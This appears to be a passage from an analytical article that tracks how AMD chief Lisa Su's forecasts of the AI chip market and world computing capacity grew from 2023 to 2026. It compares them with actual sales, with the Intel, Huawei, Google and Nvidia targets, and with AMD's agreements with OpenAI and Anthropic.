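In June 2023, Su expected the AI chip market to grow from "something like $30 billion this year" to over $150 billion in 2027, as SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted her. That December, she raised the 2027 figure to more than $400 billion. AMD also raised its estimate for 2023 from $30 billion to $45 billion, according to Reuters' *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year* (2023). The higher starting point alone would have lifted the 2027 figure to $225 billion. The rest of the increase came from raising expected annual growth from 50% to 70%, according to Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate* (2023).

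The table also lists the later forecasts. The October 2024 figure comes from a slide (AMD, 2024) and the June 2025 figure from a keynote transcript (AMD, 2025). Telecomlive's *AMD CEO Lisa Su predicts demand for AI chips may increase* quotes the July 2025 remark. The 2026 figures come from *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), a transcript of Su's July keynote, and from 财联社's *AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年* (2026), a Chinese report on her October speech.

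| Date | Forecast | Target year | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Over $150 billion | 2027 | AI chips for data centers |
| December 2023 | Over $400 billion | 2027 | AI chips for data centers |
| October 2024 | $500 billion | 2028 | AI chips for data centers |
| June 2025 | Over $500 billion | 2028 | AI chips for data centers |
| July 2025 | Over $500 billion | "A couple of years" | AI chips for data centers |
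| November 2025 | Over $1 trillion | 2030 | AI chips, server processors and networking |
| July 2026 | About $1.4 trillion | 2030 | AI chips for data centers |
| July 2026 | Almost $2 trillion | 2030 | All of AMD's markets, including PCs |
| October 2026 | Almost $1.5 trillion | 2030 | AI chips for data centers |

The amounts rise steadily, but some of the increases are smaller than they look. The $1 trillion forecast from November 2025 was twice the previous figure, but CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* (2025) pointed out that it was for a date two years later and included more products. In 2024, AMD forecast growth of just over 60% a year. At that rate, $500 billion in 2028 would become about $1.3 trillion in 2030 for AI chips alone, so the November forecast was more cautious than the earlier one.

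The October 2024 forecast may also have lowered the figure for 2027. Ten months earlier, Su had forecast $400 billion for that year, but steady growth from $45 billion in 2023 to $500 billion in 2028 would give about $310 billion. Both forecasts can be right only if growth slows to about 25% in 2028.

In July 2026, Su raised her forecast for the same set of products. She expected $1.4 trillion for AI chips and more than $200 billion for server processors, a total of at least $1.6 trillion for products she had put at $1 trillion in November 2025. Her forecast for server processors had more than tripled in under a year, from about $60 billion, because AI agents need ordinary processors to run the software tools they use.

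Press reports give different dates for Su's earlier forecasts. Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023) compares the $400 billion forecast with a projection from August 2023, and Wccftech dates the $150 billion forecast to a year before December 2023. Su had already given the $150 billion figure in June 2023. In July 2026, GamesBeat described the $500 billion estimate as half a year old, but it dates from October 2024. The increase from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion therefore took 21 months, and the target year moved from 2028 to 2030.

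### Comparing the forecasts with sales

None of Su's target years has arrived, but each forecast implies a figure for 2025 if the market grows at a steady rate. Those figures can be compared with two estimates of what buyers spent that year. AMD uses $200 billion, according to GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030*, and Epoch AI's sales data give $196 billion.

| Forecast | Implied market in 2025 | AMD's figure for 2025, relative to the forecast |
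|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $67 billion | 3 times |
| December 2023 | $134 billion | 1.5 times |
| October 2024 | $118 billion | 1.7 times |

All three forecasts were too low, and the market passed the June 2023 figure for 2027 two years early. Sales more than doubled each year, from $45 billion in 2023 to $200 billion in 2025, faster than any growth rate Su had forecast. Her current forecast of about 45% a year is her lowest so far, though it starts from a much larger market.

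The December 2023 forecast may prove quite accurate. If the market grows at a steady annual rate from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, it would reach about $440 billion in 2027, close to the forecast of "more than $400 billion" that Bloomberg called eye-popping at the time. In November 2025, Su said of her $500 billion estimate that "we were probably closer to right than wrong", and sales support that view.

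AMD's forecasts of its own AI chip sales were also too low. In December 2023 the company expected to sell $2 billion of them in 2024. By autumn 2024, Su was talking about "exceeding $5 billion", according to Creative Strategies' *AMD's Data Center Surge*. This is weaker evidence of her foresight, because companies often set sales forecasts low enough to be sure of beating them. Investors punish a missed sales forecast within months, a risk that a market forecast for 2030 doesn't carry.

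Sales in dollars are also an imperfect guide to computing capacity, since buyers may just be paying more for each chip. If the market reaches AMD's October forecast of $1.5 trillion instead of its July forecast of $1.4 trillion, the computing that buyers could afford would rise only from about 58 times the 2025 level to between 60 and 66 times.

### The yottaflop and user figures after January

Su's market forecasts have risen twice since CES, but she seems to have stopped emphasizing the yottaflop figure. Her July keynote described the growth of AI through tokens, training, the shift to inference and the market in dollars, and gave no total for the world's computing capacity. 财联社's account of the October speech has no such total either. AMD hasn't withdrawn the January forecast, and a chip company has reason to prefer dollars when it talks to investors, so the omission doesn't mean Su has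 changed her mind.

Su's claims about AI users have become stronger. In Shanghai in May, she raised her forecast from active users to daily users, and in July she spoke of "billions of people every day" using AI as if this were already happening. That is far above Microsoft's estimate for the spring, so she may have been speaking loosely or counting people who see AI summaries in search results.

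### Intel, Huawei and Google

Other technology companies have made forecasts that sound similar to AMD's but use different units.

In October 2021, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, set a goal of reaching "zettascale" with a single supercomputer by 2027. He described this as a thousandfold improvement in five years over the exaflop machines Intel was then helping to build, which are rated on 64-bit arithmetic. Intel will almost certainly miss the target. El Capitan, which led the TOP500 list in November 2025, had a measured speed of about 1.8 exaflops, less than a five-hundredth of a zettaflop, and Intel has canceled or shelved the accelerators it was developing for zettascale systems.

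At 4 bits, though, a zettaflop is now quite ordinary. About 345 Helios racks, drawing some 85 megawatts, would reach it, while 64-bit calculations would require 2.8 million of them. Someone who ignored number formats could conclude that the industry had met Intel's goal early.

Huawei's forecast is closer to AMD's because it covered the whole world. In its Intelligent World 2030 report, also from 2021, Huawei predicted that AI computing would reach 105 zettaflops at 16 bits in 2030, 500 times the 2020 level. At a steady growth rate, that meant about 4.7 zettaflops by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's chip count comes to about 20 zettaflops at 16 bits, roughly four times as much. If sales keep growing at their present rate, the world will pass Huawei's 2030 figure during 2027. Huawei's forecast was far too low even though the company sells AI chips and so had an interest in forecasting high.

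AMD's 10 yottaflops is 95 times Huawei's figure for almost the same date, but the two figures may use different precisions. If AMD counts at 4 bits, MI455X chips totaling 10 yottaflops would supply only about 1.25 yottaflops at 16 bits, or 12 times Huawei's figure.

Google's target is the most ambitious of the three. In November 2025, CNBC reported that Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, had told employees that the company must double its AI serving capacity every six months and increase it a thousandfold in four to five years. Vahdat wanted to do this at roughly the same cost and power. Serving capacity measures useful work, so better models and software count toward it as well as chips. Google could therefore increase its capacity a thousandfold with a much smaller increase in flops.

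Between October 2025 and May 2026, Google's token counts grew fast enough to double in under six months. That fits Vahdat's target so far, but seven months is a short test of a five-year plan. Shipments of Google's chips grew only about 2.5-fold in a year, compared with the fourfold growth in capacity that Vahdat asked for, so the rest would have to come from greater efficiency.

Intel's forecast was too high and Huawei's too low partly because Intel's was about the speed of a single machine and Huawei's was about the world's total computing capacity. Making one machine a thousand times as fast requires solving a series of hard engineering problems. The world's total can grow much more easily because companies can also buy more machines. AMD's forecast is also about the world's total, but at a hundred times today's capacity, simply buying more machines runs into shortages of power and money.

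### What AMD has delivered

AMD has narrowly kept to its schedule for Helios. In November 2025, AMD (2025) told investors that the system would arrive in the third quarter of 2026. In July, Su said it was in full production, and volume deliveries began in September, the last month of that quarter. According to Kovar, Su told analysts that by early November Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks online and were running their latest models on them. Reuters described Meta as still testing early systems, according to 박 (2026). AMD hasn't said how many racks it has shipped, and it expects production to keep rising through the first half of 2027.

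AMD's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion, up 45% from a year earlier (Blackwood, 2026). Data centers brought in almost two-thirds of it. Revenue from PCs and games fell 8%, and Su expects PC shipments to fall by at least 10% in 2027 because memory has become so expensive. AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with $10.3 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (AMD, 2026).

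Su expects revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027, with about 80% of it from data centers. If revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was around $10 billion, AMD is on course for about $52 billion this year, and 80% growth would bring that to roughly $93 billion in 2027. A year earlier, the company's long-term target was more than 35% annual growth. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that server processor revenue may double in 2027. In August, Su forecast growth of more than 70% for those processors, so ordinary processors account for part of the improvement.

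Analysts had estimated 2027 sales of AMD's Instinct AI chips alone at about $30 billion. Su called that "probably too low" on the August earnings call, according to *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue* (Wang, 2026). Sales of $30 billion would be about 7% of the 2027 market that AMD's own forecast implies. The double-digit share that Su promised investors in November 2025 would require at least $44 billion.

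So far, AMD's growth doesn't seem to have come at Nvidia's expense. Prickett Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, finds that AMD is roughly keeping pace with the market and hasn't taken share from Nvidia in AI systems. This means AMD's sales are growing mainly because customers are buying more AI hardware overall, which makes its growth better evidence of rising world demand than if it had taken sales from Nvidia.

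### The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements

OpenAI has agreed to install up to six gigawatts of AMD chips. The first gigawatt was due to start in the second half of 2026 and continue into 2027, and Su said in July that this was "exactly on track". Anthropic's agreement is for up to two gigawatts, due to start in the first half of 2027. Anthropic tested AMD's previous chip before committing. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said on stage in July that one engineer had connected a rack to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and left it to improve the chips' performance over a weekend. If switching suppliers is now that easy, AMD could win more orders, but it could also lose customers more easily.

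These agreements are large for AMD but small compared with 10 yottaflops. Eight gigawatts would power between 23,000 and 33,000 Helios racks, depending on whether the figure includes cooling and other overheads. The racks' combined peak would be 70 to 95 zettaflops at 4-bit precision, which is close to AMD's figure for the whole world in 2025 but less than 1% of the forecast. Later chips would raise this total.

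Deployments planned for 2027 fit AMD's forecast better. Kovar reports that customers plan roughly three gigawatts of AMD deployments that year, which would add about 26 to 35 zettaflops. On a steady path to 10 yottaflops, the world would have to add about 380 zettaflops in 2027. AMD would supply 7% to 9% of that, roughly in line with its market share.

The "up to" figures in both agreements are maximums, and AMD has offered both customers money or shares as an incentive. OpenAI can earn AMD stock as it installs the chips, and AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic, according to the profile of Su published with *Advancing AI 2026*. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, that investment is about 8% of what Anthropic would spend on two gigawatts. A discount of that size wouldn't persuade a company to buy chips it had no use for, so the Anthropic agreement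 is better evidence of demand than the OpenAI one, though racks that customers have already paid for and switched on are better evidence than either.

### What the record is worth

Su's past forecasts have been too low, but that is weak evidence that 10 yottaflops is too low as well. All of the forecasts that can be compared with sales so far come from the same boom, so they count as one correct judgment about AI's growth rather than several independent ones. If AI spending grows faster than everyone expects for three years, every forecast from the beginning of that period will look too cautious, including those by people with no special insight.

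The internet boom of the 1990s shows how such a record can mislead. Traffic doubled about every 100 days for a while in 1995 and 1996, and telecom executives kept citing that rate for years. Traffic did keep growing fast, but by 1997 it was doubling only about once a year, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko later showed. The executives' rate overstated yearly growth by a factor of about six. Companies laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed, and many of them went bankrupt.

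Sellers also gain from high forecasts. AMD's shares rose 5.5% in early trading after Su presented the trillion-dollar market and new growth targets, according to *AMD climbs after outlining plan for steep growth* (2025), although BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the first forecast, of fivefold growth, "failed to dazzle" investors. A high forecast can also persuade suppliers to build factories and make customers order early for fear of shortages. Prickett Morgan writes that optimism is part of Su's job and warns that the industry could build all this capacity and customers might not come.

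Nvidia's forecast agrees with AMD's after adjusting for the fact that Nvidia's covers all AI infrastructure and AMD's covers only chips. Jensen Huang expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by 2030, according to China Daily (2025). If chips make up a third to a half of a data center's cost, AMD's $1.4 trillion implies total spending of $2.8 trillion to $4.2 trillion. But this is weak confirmation, because Nvidia also sells chips and hears about future demand from many of the same customers.

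In July, Su said AMD changes its view of the market every few months "based on what our customers are saying". She also said that month that a market forecast is "probably not going to be right". That applies to her own forecasts too, which are mostly based on the plans of a few large buyers. If those buyers cut their plans, her forecasts will also fall, probably with little warning.

That makes the orders more informative than the forecasts, but the orders don't extend far enough ahead. Su says AMD knows which data centers its chips will go into in 2027. On the steady path to 10 yottaflops, the world would have only about 6% of that amount by the end of 2027.
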